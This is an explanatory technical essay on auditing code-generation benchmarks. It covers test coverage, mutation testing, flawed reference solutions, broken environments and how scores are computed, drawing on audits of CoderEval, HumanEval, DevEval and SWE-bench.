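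*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, assumes that the tests check part of what the prompt requires, and that the reference solution meets every requirement but also makes some incidental choices. A requirement that no test checks can lead to a false pass. The Django test violates this assumption because it checks one of the reference's incidental choices. So each new test may catch wrong solutions, but it may also turn another incidental choice into a requirement.

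### How CoderEval got its tests

Yu and colleagues started with each project's existing unit tests and measured their branch coverage of each target function. A branch is one of the paths that code can take at a decision point such as an `if` statement, and branch coverage is the share of branches that the tests execute. When a function had less than 100% coverage, the paper's first author wrote more tests by hand, aiming for full coverage where possible.

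The team then had to match tests to functions, since running a project's whole test suite on every generated solution would take too long. They used a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and kept every test that calls the target function, directly or through other functions. If `test_page` calls `render_page`, and `render_page` calls `clean_tags`, then `test_page` counts as a test of `clean_tags`.

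These tests relied on testing frameworks such as JUnit, so software finally converted them into ordinary functions in a new file that can run by itself. This lets CoderEval's platform start every task's tests in the same way.

CoderEval's call graph is static, meaning software builds it by reading the code without running it. Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) object in *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?* that a static graph misses some connections. For example, a test may start the program as a separate process, as a user would from the command line, so the test's code contains no call that leads to the target function. Each relevant test that the graph misses makes a false pass more likely.

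Liang and colleagues also left CoderEval's number of tests blank in their benchmark comparison, because they found that its public data omitted the tests. Other teams have run the tests, which probably come with the execution platform, but anyone who downloads only the task data can't see what a solution has to do to pass.

### Why full coverage can miss a wrong answer

Suppose that children under 12 pay 5 for a ticket and everyone else pays 10:

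```python
def ticket_price(age):
    if age < 12:
        return 5
    return 10

assert ticket_price(8) == 5
assert ticket_price(30) == 10
```

The two tests execute both branches, so coverage is 100%. If a model writes `age <= 12` instead, both tests still pass, although a 12-year-old pays the wrong price. Coverage measures which code the tests run, so it doesn't show whether they include the inputs on which a wrong solution gives a different result.

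The figure also covers only the branches in the reference solution. A model might add a discount for people over 65 that the prompt doesn't mention. Neither test uses an age over 65, so the extra branch never runs and the function passes.

Current models still make boundary mistakes like this one. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write functions that merge overlapping or touching intervals, in an experiment that repeatedly kept the highest-scoring solutions. The winning solution also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which don't touch. The visible tests checked only that 1–2 and 2–3 become 1–3, which the wrong code does correctly. A visible test that 1–2 and 3–4 stay separate would have exposed the mistake. In two runs of 96 solutions each, 90 and 93 scored highly and passed every visible test but failed the hidden ones. These rates are much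 higher than ordinary sampling would produce, because the scores came partly from another language model, which praised the faulty line.

### Developers' tests, model-written tests and random tests

Benchmark builders can reuse the project's tests, have a language model write new ones, or generate inputs at random. The table compares one benchmark for each approach.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the inputs | Source of the expected results | Average tests per task | Best score when published |
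|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoCod | 980 | Project developers | Project developers | 314 | 27.4% (GPT-4o) |
| R2E-Eval1 | 246 | GPT-4 Turbo | Reference solution | 11.5 | About 50% (GPT-4) |
| Code2Bench, standalone Python | 217 | Random generator | Reference solution | About 500 | 40.1% (Claude Sonnet 4) |

The scores don't show which tests are strictest, because the tasks, the models and the context in the prompts all differ.

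RepoCod, Liang and colleagues' own benchmark, takes its tasks from 11 popular Python projects, including scikit-learn, sympy and flask. Each target function has a docstring of more than ten lines. To find the relevant tests, the team first ran each project's whole test suite. They then replaced one target function at a time with code that always fails, ran the suite again and kept the tests that changed from pass to fail. This finds connections that a static call graph misses, and it leaves out tests that would pass whatever the model wrote. Each task would otherwise need an average of 17,974 tests, and the selection cut the time for an evaluation from 216.9 hours to 22.6.

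RepoCod averages 314 tests per task, but many of them may run the target function only while checking something else, and they may give it much the same input each time. The count can therefore overstate how thoroughly the function is tested. Low scores may reflect hard tasks rather than strict tests. RepoCod's reference solutions average 332 tokens, about three times as many as CoderEval's, and GPT-4o reached only 28.6% even when the search for related code used the reference solution itself.

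RepoCod also shows that whether code passes can depend on what the developers chose to test. For one task from the astronomy library astropy, GPT-4o wrote code identical to the original except for the wording of an error message. It passed, but it would have failed if a test had checked the exact wording. GPT-4o's code for a scikit-learn task failed, and one difference from the original was that it didn't reject invalid values of a setting. Whether that omission is a mistake depends on what the docstring asks for.

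Many projects have few tests or none, so *R2E* (Jain, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write them. The model only has to set up the inputs and choose what to compare, because each test runs the original function and the generated one on the same inputs and checks that the results match. One target function reads a folder of radio signal recordings. Its test creates a temporary folder of small files, runs both functions on it and compares the number of results and details such as each recording's size. A generated function could get any property that the test doesn't compare wrong and still pass.

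This approach produces more usable tests than also asking the model to predict the correct outputs. For functions that depend only on their own file, the original function passed 52.4% of the test sets that compared outputs and 35.4% of those with predicted outputs. For functions that also depend on other files, the figures were 35.0% and 30.7%.

For R2E, Jain and colleagues kept only functions whose tests had high branch coverage, 92.2% on average, but they called coverage a "softer check" and suggested mutation testing as an improvement. Liang and colleagues criticise R2E for not verifying that its tests are correct. The inputs are a bigger concern than the expected outputs, because the original function produces the outputs, while the model that writes the tests might choose an input the function was never meant to handle.

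*Code2Bench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses property-based testing. In this technique, a programmer describes the kind of input a function takes and a property that must always hold, and software generates hundreds of inputs, including awkward ones such as empty lists and zeros. In Code2Bench, the property is that the generated function returns the same result as the reference solution. The benchmark excludes every function for which the generated inputs didn't reach all the branches. It also excludes functions that depend on other project code, so it can't test how well a model works inside a project.

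Testing on many random inputs helps catch rare mistakes. A solution that is wrong on 1% of inputs has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of passing ten random tests, but less than a 1% chance of passing 500. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, 6.9% of solutions to the standalone Python tasks passed at least 98% of the tests but not all of them. They argue that simpler benchmarks would have accepted these solutions. This is probably true of many, although a person writing ten tests would deliberately include some edge cases. The 6.9% figure also doesn't separate real mistakes from cases where the model and the reference handled an unspecified input differently.

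### The reference solution's quirks and bugs

Comparing outputs with the reference solution makes everything the reference does part of the task, whether or not the description mentions it. Consider this function:

```python
def average(values):
    """Return the average of the values."""
    if not values:
        return None
    return sum(values) / len(values)
```

For an empty list, the reference returns `None`. A model given only the docstring might write code that returns 0 or lets Python raise an error. Either would be reasonable, but both fail if a test compares the results for an empty list. Requiring full branch coverage guarantees such a test, because only an empty input reaches the `return None` line. High coverage can therefore cause false fails as well as prevent false passes.

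Zhang and colleagues call the reference solution a "perfect" source of right answers. It is perfect for checking that new code behaves like the old code, which a developer might want when rewriting a function for speed, but less suitable for checking code against a short description.

Jain and colleagues tried to reduce the problem in two ways. They had a language model rewrite each docstring using the tests and examples of real inputs and outputs, so that the description would cover more of what the tests check. They then reviewed the tasks by hand and removed functions with peculiar special cases that a simple docstring couldn't explain. Removing these functions makes the benchmark fairer but less like real projects, where such special cases are common.

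A bug in the reference is worse than a quirk because it can make correct solutions fail. Liu and colleagues found many such bugs in HumanEval in 2023 while building EvalPlus, a system for adding tests to existing benchmarks. For each problem, they had ChatGPT suggest about 30 inputs. Software then made small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about 1,000 more. For 83 of the 164 problems, they also wrote rules to exclude invalid inputs, such as a negative number where the function expects a positive one.

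The new version, HumanEval+, averages 764.1 tests per problem, compared with 9.6 in the original, counted the same way. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so the new tests rejected 20 solutions that the old ones had accepted. ChatGPT's score fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, fell only from 71.3% to 67.1% and overtook ChatGPT, so false passes had affected the ranking as well as the scores.

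EvalPlus takes its expected outputs from the reference solutions, so the researchers first checked these. They wrote their own solution to every problem and compared it with OpenAI's on the new inputs. They found defects in 18 of OpenAI's 164 solutions, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

One of the ten is `valid_date`, which should return True if a date exists. It contains this check for the months with 30 days:

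```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

The author meant to reject a date in one of these months if the day is below 1 or above 30. But Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so it reads the condition as if it had these brackets:

```python
if (month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1) or day > 30:
```

For 31 December 1999, the part in brackets is false because December isn't in the list. The other part, `day > 30`, is true because the day is 31. The whole condition is therefore true, and the function rejects a real date. It also rejects the last day of the other six months that have 31 days. The remedy is to put the brackets around the two conditions on the day:

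```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and (day < 1 or day > 30):
```

HumanEval's original tests had fixed expected values and used no date that exposed this bug, so it did not affect scores. If someone had generated hundreds of random dates and used this function's outputs as the expected results, every correct solution would have failed.

The functions in repository benchmarks have usually been used more than HumanEval's, so fewer of them may contain obvious bugs. But they contain more undocumented behaviour, and other parts of the project may depend on it. A benchmark builder who uses the reference solution to produce expected results should at least read the cases where solutions from several strong models give the same result and the reference gives a different one.

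### Checking the tests with deliberate mistakes

Mutation testing measures whether tests notice mistakes, which coverage cannot do. Software makes many copies of the reference solution, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The faulty copies are called mutants. If at least one test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. The mutation score is the share they kill:

mutation score = mutants killed / mutants created

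In `ticket_price`, one mutant would replace `<` with `<=`. The tests for ages 8 and 30 don't kill it, so the builder knows a test case is missing. A third test, with age 12, kills it and would also reject model-written code with the same mistake.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) used this method in *RepoMasterEval* on 288 Python and TypeScript tasks from six repositories. In each task, the model completes a file that is missing all or part of a function. The mutants had changes such as a different constant, a swapped arithmetic operator, a deleted statement or a missing error handler. When mutants survived, developers wrote more tests by hand or with help from a GPT model.

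| | Python, before | Python, after | TypeScript, before | TypeScript, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | 71% | 72% | 42% | 42% |
| Mutation score | 73.6% | 84.5% | 58.0% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Base score | 43.5% | 40.9% | 37.6% | 30.6% |
| StarCoder 2 score | 20.9% | 16.5% | 19.1% | 17.3% |

The new tests killed many more mutants but, as expected, barely changed coverage, since the team had chosen only gaps in code that the existing tests already executed. A builder looking only at coverage would have seen no reason to add them, yet the new tests rejected solutions from nearly every model. The original tests had therefore inflated the scores, though the ranking of the six models stayed the same in both languages.

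Some mutants still survived, about one in six for Python and one in three for TypeScript. In principle the team repeats the process until none are left, but no test can detect a mutant that doesn't change what the function returns. A mutation score below 100% may therefore be the best a builder can achieve, and someone has to read the surviving mutants to check whether any could still be caught.

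Mutants also only approximate the mistakes that models make. In EvalPlus, Liu and colleagues tried to replace their hundreds of tests per problem with a small selection, added to HumanEval's original tests. They chose the selection in three ways, to keep the same branch coverage, to kill the same mutants, or to reject the same wrong answers from other models. GPT-4 had 20 solutions that passed the original tests but failed the full set, and the table shows how many of them each selection caught, as calculated from GPT-4's scores.

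| Tests | Average per problem | GPT-4's score | Wrong solutions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% | 0 |
| Selected for branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% | 4 |
| Selected to kill mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% | 9 |
| Selected to reject other models' wrong answers | 13.8 | 78.7% | 16 |
| All of HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2% | 20 |

Tests selected using mutants caught more than twice as many of GPT-4's mistakes as almost the same number of tests selected by coverage. The advantage was smaller for ChatGPT and disappeared for some weaker models. Selecting tests that caught other models' wrong answers worked best for every model in the comparison, probably because models tend to make similar mistakes. These wrong answers are also easy to obtain, since running a benchmark on a few models produces many of them. But somebody must first establish that they are wrong, which EvalPlus could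 do only because it already had the larger set of tests.

Researchers disagree about how well either measure predicts whether tests will find real bugs. Two well-known studies of mostly human-written tests found that much of the apparent benefit of high coverage or a high mutation score came from having more tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the analysis with about 101,000 tests that 11 language models had written for Java methods with known bugs. When the models saw the correct version of the code, some coverage measures and the mutation score helped predict which model's tests would detect the bug. When the models saw the buggy version, coverage was no longer reliable, and mutation testing couldn't be used because it requires tests that the unmodified code passes.

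A benchmark builder is normally in the better of these positions, because the reference solution is supposed to be correct. The measures are therefore worth using, but only after someone has checked the reference. For the 11% of HumanEval problems with defective reference solutions, tests with a perfect mutation score could have been enforcing the defect.

### Tracing each test to the description

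Finding a false fail requires comparing the tests with the description. Coverage and mutation testing can't find one because they use only the tests and the reference solution. *Relic* (2026) states that a benchmark may hide its test cases but not its requirements. If the description asks for support for JSON and CSV files, a hidden test can fairly use an unfamiliar JSON file but not a YAML file. A request to write an error log doesn't justify a test that accepts only one exact message.

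Gozel applied this idea to every hidden check in the experiment with merged intervals, which had 13 checks across four small Python tasks. Each check had to correspond to a sentence in the task's specification, but two did not. One required the interval function to leave its input list unchanged, and the other required a function that reads durations to raise a type error for certain invalid inputs. Gozel found both problems only after the experiment ended, and reran all the stored solutions to measure their effect.

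Removing the unjustified checks did not change how many solutions counted as wrong, but it lowered the average share of hidden checks passed on the interval task, from 0.68 to 0.52 in one run and from 0.67 to 0.51 in the other. Every solution had passed the check for an unchanged list, so that check had raised the average. For example, a solution that had passed two of three checks passed only one of two after the removal. Pass@k gives no partial credit, so a check that every solution passes does not affect it.

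Gozel also ran 16 deliberately broken solutions through the hidden tests, and 15 failed. The other one sorted the caller's list. A test checked that the list was unchanged, but it missed this because its example list was already sorted. The specification never said that the function must not change the list, though, so it is doubtful whether that solution was wrong. Planting mistakes exposes weak tests, so it works well alongside tracing, which exposes unjustified ones.

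Tracing 13 checks by hand is easy, but a benchmark with hundreds of tasks needs a faster method. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests and judge whether every reasonable solution would pass. They flagged a task only if both models judged that some would fail. This method flagged 89% of the tasks known to have overly strict tests and 4% of the tasks known to be fine.

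The method flagged 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. The 30 best systems on Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. To check whether the tests were causing failures, the researchers had Claude loosen the unjustified requirements and retested 2,186 failed solutions, of which 61% passed.

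Some of the 61% may be wrong, because looser tests also let through some wrong solutions. When the researchers forced Claude to loosen tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the solutions that had failed then passed. The gap between 61% and 29% still suggests that strict tests had rejected many good solutions. These tasks ask for bug fixes rather than single functions, so the rates may not carry over to benchmarks like CoderEval. The cause is similar, though. Developers write tests to check their own code and have no reason to allow for every other way of writing it.

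When a test requires behaviour that the description doesn't state or imply, the builder can either remove the test or add the requirement to the description. Adding the requirement is better if other parts of the project rely on the behaviour, while removing the test is better if the behaviour is an accident of the original code, such as returning results in an order that nobody needs.

Descriptions revised to fit the tests need their own review. For the benchmark in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), three models from different companies read each specification with the hidden tests and the existing code, but without the reference solution. All three had to agree that the specification gave a competent engineer enough information to pass. The final benchmark has 4,404 approved specifications, including 575 for tasks that no model had solved without seeing the tests, so a task that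 every model fails may still be fair. But the people who wrote the specifications and the models that reviewed them had all seen the hidden tests, which makes it much easier to find a requirement in a vague sentence.

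## Running the reference solutions and setting up the environment

A correct function can fail fair tests if the machine that runs them has the wrong version of a package or lacks a file. The simplest way to find such problems is to run the reference solution. It worked when the developers wrote it, so if it fails now, something is probably wrong with the tests, the environment or the harness, and a model's solution may fail for the same reason. Audits of CoderEval have found that between 4% and 17% of its reference solutions fail.

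### CoderEval's setup

Yu and colleagues built CoderEval's platform on a Docker image, a packaged copy of a Linux system with its files and software already installed. Anyone who runs the image gets the same system, whatever else is on their computer. The 43 Python projects need different versions of Python and of the same packages, so the team set up each project separately:

1. They used pyenv, a tool for switching between Python versions, to select the latest version named in the project's documentation or in the settings for its automated tests.
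2. They used venv to create a virtual environment, a folder of packages for that project alone.
3. They installed the project's dependencies with pip, Python's package installer.
4. They ran the project's original tests to check that the setup worked.

All ten Java projects run on Java 17. The platform compiles the test file in advance, inserts the generated function, recompiles the changed files and starts the tests. If compilation fails, the tests don't run and the task counts as failed. Otherwise, the verdict depends on the test program's exit code. A missing library can therefore produce the same verdict as a mistake in the generated function.

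### How a working setup breaks

A Docker image preserves the packages its builders installed, but someone who rebuilds the environment from the project's files may get different versions. If a project requires `requests>=2.0`, pip may install a release from years after the developers last tested their code. That release may have renamed or removed something the project uses. Recording the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, prevents this.

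Tests can also depend on things outside the code. A test may read a data file through a path that works only from the project's main folder, or contact a web service that has since changed or that the sandbox blocks. Software converted CoderEval's tests into new files that run without the original testing framework. Frameworks often do some setup before each test, such as creating a temporary folder, and a converted test can fail if the conversion leaves this out.

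Some tests stop working simply because time passes:

```python
from datetime import date

def is_expired(end_date):
    """Return True if the end date has passed."""
    return end_date < date.today()

assert not is_expired(date(2025, 12, 31))
```

This test passed until the end of 2025 and has failed every day since, although nobody changed the code. Other tests are flaky, meaning they give different results on repeated runs of the same code. A test might rely on random numbers, for example, or on two processes finishing in a particular order.

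### Three validation runs

A benchmark builder can find many of these problems by running code that is already known to be correct or incorrect. First, the reference solution must pass the tests. The reference solution for `is_expired` would have passed in 2025 but would fail today because the test is outdated.

Second, an empty or dummy function must fail. If the body of `is_expired` is just `return None`, the test above passes, because Python treats `None` as false in a condition. Since the start of 2026, the correct function has failed this test while the dummy still passes. Adding `assert is_expired(date(2020, 1, 1))` would catch the dummy, and using a fixed date as today in the test would keep the correct function from failing.

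Third, repeated runs of the same code must agree. If a test fails at random with probability p, the chance that r runs include at least one pass and one fail is:

1 − p^r − (1 − p)^r

If a test fails one time in ten, three runs will give differing results with probability 1 − 0.001 − 0.729 = 0.27, so they reveal the problem only 27% of the time. Ten runs would reveal it about 65% of the time. Repeated runs on the same day can't expose a test like the one for `is_expired`, which gives the same result all day, so it is worth rerunning the reference solutions whenever someone uses the benchmark.

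Benchmarks of bug fixes often combine the first two runs. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu et al., 2026) ran each task's tests on the project before and after the official fix. The tests for the bug had to fail before the fix and pass after it, and the other tests had to pass both times. This removed 34 of the 523 tasks left after earlier filters: 14 of 239 from SWE-bench Verified, 6 of 209 from SWE-bench Pro and 14 of 75 from SWE-bench Multilingual. People had already checked the SWE-bench Verified tasks by hand, so manual review doesn't replace running the tests.

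### Three audits of CoderEval

Khojah and colleagues ran CoderEval's Python reference solutions before building their prompt experiment and dropped the nine that failed. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) audited the benchmark more thoroughly, in both languages, for *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. They wanted to use CoderEval's tests to grade language models that judge whether code is correct. If an incorrect function passed a weak test, a model that correctly rejected the function would be marked wrong.

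They first ran the reference solutions, then functions with an empty body, and then dummy functions containing only a return statement. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) repeated these checks on the Java tasks and added a check for flaky tests.

| Audit | Reference fails | Empty function passes | Dummy function passes | Flaky | Tasks left of 230 |
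|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, 2024 | 9 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 221 |
| Python, 2025 | 39 | 0 | 1 | not reported | 190 |
| Java, 2025 | 20 | 9 | 17 | not reported | 184 |
| Java, 2026 | 20 | 9 | 17 | 3 | 181 |

The first three counts are the same in both Java audits, but the same researchers worked on both, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Together, the checks removed 49 of the 230 Java tasks (21%).

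These faults can both raise and lower scores. Someone who submitted only empty and dummy functions would pass 26 of the Java tasks and score 11.3%, compared with 13.9% for CodeGen, the weakest model in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Submitting every reference solution word for word would score only 91.3%.

The empty and dummy functions expose different weak tests in Java. Java's compiler rejects an empty body in a method that has to return a value, so the nine empty functions that passed must belong to methods that return nothing. These methods work by changing something else, like an object or a file, and these nine tests pass without that change. The 17 dummy functions that passed return a fixed value such as `null` or 0, so their tests either expect that value or don't check the result. The real number of weak tests could be higher, because a test that only ever expects `true` would reject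 a dummy that returns `false` but accept one that returns `true`.

The Python results are harder to interpret. A Python function without a return statement returns `None`, so an empty function and one containing only `return None` should get the same test result. In the audit, however, none of the empty functions passed, while one of the `return None` functions did. The empty functions may have had no body, which is a syntax error in Python, or that one test may be flaky.

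The dummy check was also weaker in Python. For Java, the researchers chose a value of the right type for each function, but for Python they always used `None`. A weak test that accepts 0 or an empty list would still reject `None`. The counts of 1 and 26 therefore probably overstate how much better CoderEval's Python tests are than its Java tests.

### Nine failures or 39

Both Python audits started from the same 230 tasks, and neither team explains why the reference solutions failed. Only nine failed for Khojah and colleagues, so at least 30 of the 39 that failed for Crupi and colleagues must have passed in the earlier audit. The code in those 30 or more reference solutions is unlikely to be the problem. Something else must have differed, and there are several possibilities:

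- The package versions may have been different. Khojah and colleagues created separate virtual environments for the projects, and even a careful rebuild at another time could have installed other releases.
- The teams may have run the tests differently. Some of CoderEval's Python tests set a variable called `isT` to False when a result is wrong. Khojah and colleagues added the line `assert isT` so that a wrong result would raise an error. If they checked the reference solutions before adding it, some wrong results may have counted as passes, and nine would be too low.
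- The time limits may have differed. Khojah and colleagues allowed 60 seconds per function, and a shorter limit would fail a slow reference solution.
- Some tests may depend on the date or on a web service that changed between the two audits.

Some reference solutions may also have failed from the start, because Yu and colleagues could have introduced mistakes when they added tests and converted them to a new format.

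The error messages would narrow down the cause of the failures. For instance, an ImportError would point to the packages, and a timeout to the time limit. Comparing the two lists of failing tasks would also show whether the nine are among the 39.

Comparing the number of tasks at each dependency level before and after Khojah and colleagues' audit shows that seven of the nine failures came from the 84 functions that need no project code, and two from the 146 that do. Of the seven, two were self-contained, three used the standard library and two used public packages. The other two needed code from their own class or file, and none of the nine needed other files in the project.

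One might expect the opposite, since functions with more connections to a project have more ways to break. The pattern suggests that missing project code did not cause most of the nine failures. Functions that use the standard library often read the clock, open files or start other programs, which could make them sensitive to the environment. But with only nine failures, the pattern may be due to chance.

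### HumanEval/32

Reference solutions can also fail on HumanEval, whose problems need no project or extra packages. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) used EvalPlus's extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, which have 542 problems in total. The reference solutions for HumanEval/32 and Mbpp/590 failed the extended tests "in this harness", so Dong excluded both problems, leaving 540.

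EvalPlus's expected results come from the reference solution itself, so an ordinary bug in the reference wouldn't make it fail these tests. It can fail only if its code gives a different result when run again or the harness compares results differently.

Dong doesn't give a cause, but rounding is one possibility. HumanEval/32 asks for a value of x at which a polynomial equals zero. A computer can usually only approximate that value, so whether a solution passes depends on how much error the harness allows. Dong sensibly limits the claim with the words "in this harness", because both problems may work in others.

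Dong also excluded the problems before generating any solutions. This is good practice because a researcher who removes broken tasks after seeing the results could, even unintentionally, remove the ones that make a favourite method look bad.

### Failing tasks in DevEval

DevEval comes without a sandboxed environment, so each team has to build its own. In *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Generation with Call Chain-Aware Multi-View Context*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 1,742 of DevEval's 1,874 tasks to test the retrieval system RepoScope. They dropped the other 132 because the reference solution failed or the data had the wrong line numbers for the target function. They don't report how many tasks had each fault.

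In the DyCoder experiment, by a different team, 209 of 1,825 reference solutions failed, which Liu and colleagues linked to the missing sandbox.

We can compare these two numbers in the same way as the CoderEval audits. At most 132 reference solutions failed in the RepoScope experiment. If the 1,825 tasks all come from the original 1,874, at least 77 of the 209 that failed in the DyCoder experiment must have passed in the RepoScope experiment. A better environment would have made those tasks usable.

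RepoScope also dropped 23 of CoderEval's 230 Python tasks because the data listed the wrong file for the target function and its software couldn't find it. These tasks may have been solvable, and DyCoder used all 230. Researchers have therefore published results for "CoderEval Python" based on 230, 221, 207 or 190 tasks.

### Repair, exclude or count as failures

The DyCoder team counted the 209 tasks as failures, which capped every score at 88.5%. With DyCoder's context, Qwen3-Coder scored 46.88%. Excluding the 209 tasks would leave the number of solved tasks unchanged but reduce the total from 1,825 to 1,616:

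46.88% × 1,825 / 1,616 ≈ 52.9%

Repairing the tasks could have produced any score from 46.9%, if the model solved none of them, to 58.3%, if it solved them all.

| Treatment of the 209 tasks | Qwen3-Coder's score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 46.9% | 88.5% |
| Exclude | 52.9% | 100% |
| Repair | 46.9% to 58.3% | 100% |

Repairing broken tasks is the best option when it is practical, because it keeps the original mix of tasks. The fix may be as simple as installing an older package release or adding a missing data file. But someone has to diagnose each failure, and they may be tempted to loosen a test until the reference solution passes, which may let wrong solutions through. A repaired benchmark also needs a new version number, because its scores are no longer comparable with the old ones.

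Excluding the broken tasks takes less work and makes the score easier to read, since 100% is possible again, but the remaining tasks may differ from the ones removed. A function that needs an unusual package or a network connection is more likely to break, and perhaps also harder to write. 52.9% is a good estimate for the full benchmark only if the model would have solved the broken tasks at the same rate as the others.

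Counting tasks as failures when their reference solutions fail keeps the total at 1,825, but it may not make results comparable between teams. The 209 failures occurred in one environment, and another team would probably get a different number. It can also be unfair to a model, because its solution might not use the missing package that made the reference fail.

Whether a study excludes tasks or counts them as failures hardly affects comparisons within that study. In the DyCoder experiment, excluding the 209 tasks multiplies every DevEval score by the same factor, about 1.13, so the ranking and the relative differences stay the same.

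Comparing scores between studies is harder. Without repository context, GPT-4o mini scored 7.69% on DevEval in the RepoScope experiment and 5.18% in the DyCoder experiment. Excluding the 209 tasks would raise the lower score to 5.85%, closing only about a quarter of the gap. The rest must come from other differences, such as the prompts or the exact tasks.

If an empty function passes a task's tests, the builder can add a test that it would fail, or remove the task. Counting such tasks as failures would make little sense, because most real solutions would pass.

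For most benchmarks, the best approach is to repair the tasks that are easy to fix, exclude the other broken ones before testing any model, and publish the list of excluded tasks. Other researchers can then use the same list, or recalculate the scores if they disagree with it.

### Building environments automatically

CoderEval required setting up 53 projects by hand, which is manageable, but a benchmark with hundreds of projects needs automation. Several teams have tested how well AI agents can set up projects.

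*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 334 reported issues from 40 repositories in nine programming languages. For each issue, an agent received the repository, a description of the problem and the correct fix. It had to build a working Docker environment and write a test that failed on the old code and passed on the fixed code. The researchers ran every test three times to allow for flaky results.

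The best of ten models, DeepSeek-v3.1, succeeded on 37.7% of the issues. On average, the attempts ended like this:

| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Success | 30.6% |
| The Docker image didn't build | 36.1% |
| The test script was missing or didn't run | 18.1% |
| The test passed on the old, unfixed code | 12.7% |
| The finished environment lacked something the test needed | 2.6% |

Stronger models wrote better test scripts but were hardly better at building the Docker image. With SWE-Builder, which divides the work between four agents and sends them back to fix errors, the success rate averaged over the ten models was 54.5% for Go, about 37% for Python and about 11% for Java. Go has a standard way to list and install dependencies, whereas Java builds often need particular versions of system tools. With RepoLaunch, which uses a single agent, the average success rate was only 8.9%.

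The agents were also poor at recognising their own failures. With SWE-Builder, they submitted an environment and test for 45.9% of the issues, but a third of these submissions were wrong. In most of the wrong ones, the test passed on the unfixed code. A test that accepts an empty function has the same fault, and a simple validation run exposes it.

Newer models do better at setting up the environment. In Guan and colleagues' SWE-Cycle experiments, published in May 2026, agents started from a bare system with only the programming language installed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully solved 78.1% of these setup tasks, and the weakest of the six models solved 45.4%. Models released since then are probably better.

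Comparing the two sets of results doesn't directly measure progress, because the SWE-Cycle task was easier. The agent didn't have to write a test, and the evaluator checked that the packages loaded and that the testing software could find the project's tests, but not that the tests passed. Some reference solutions could still fail in an environment that met this standard, so a builder who relies on agents needs the validation runs as much as one who works by hand.

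### When the harness is at fault

To examine how often scoring software gets the verdict wrong, Guan and colleagues also compared ordinary scoring scripts with SWE-Judge, an AI agent that reads the submitted work, runs it and studies the logs. Human reviewers then judged a sample of 371 cases in which the two disagreed. They agreed with SWE-Judge in 98.6% of these cases and with the script in 0.5%.

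In 36.0% of the scripts' mistakes, the script was too strict and rejected a valid alternative, and in 27.0% it was too lenient. In another 32.8%, the scoring process failed, so the result gave little information about the submitted work.

These percentages describe a sample of disagreements, so they don't show how often scripts fail overall. Only 93 of the 371 cases involved writing code. The rest involved setting up environments or writing tests, where a script has to handle whatever files an agent leaves behind. A harness that inserts one function and runs a fixed set of tests is simpler and should break less often.

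When the environment breaks, the resulting failures look the same as a model's mistakes in a plain record of passes and fails. Saving the full error message for every failure makes it possible to tell them apart. Running the reference solutions in the same batch as the models' solutions also helps, because if the reference solutions suddenly start failing, the environment has changed. This can't catch problems that only a model's output triggers, such as the stray Unicode characters that made correct HumanEval solutions fail, so someone also has to read a sample of the failed solutions.

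## Computing, comparing and interpreting the scores

After repairing or excluding the broken tasks, researchers have to decide which total to divide by when computing the score. If a model solves 60 of CoderEval's Python tasks, its score is 26.1% of the original 230 tasks, 27.1% of the 221 that Khojah and colleagues kept, or 31.6% of the 190 left after the strictest audit.

These figures assume that the audits removed none of the 60 solved tasks. This is reasonable for Python, where nearly all the removed tasks had a reference solution that failed, so a model's solution would usually have failed too. It is less reasonable for Java, where 26 of the 49 removed tasks had tests that an empty or dummy function could pass. Most real solutions would pass them too. If a model's 60 solved Java tasks included these 26 but no other removed task, its score would fall from 26.1% to 34/181, or 18.8%. If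 they included none of the 49, it would rise to 33.1%. Converting an old score to a new set of tasks therefore requires knowing which tasks the model solved.

### Sampling error

A benchmark's tasks are a small sample of the functions its builders could have chosen. For a pass rate p on n tasks, with one attempt at each, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 230 tasks and a pass rate of 25%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 230), or about 5.6 percentage points. A score of 25% is therefore compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 31%.

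In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) divides this uncertainty into prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and data noise arises because a different set of questions would have been easier or harder. Running the benchmark again measures only prediction noise. Yu and colleagues ran each CoderEval experiment ten times and found a standard deviation of about one point, which doesn't include data noise because every run used the same 230 tasks. Averaging more attempts per task reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

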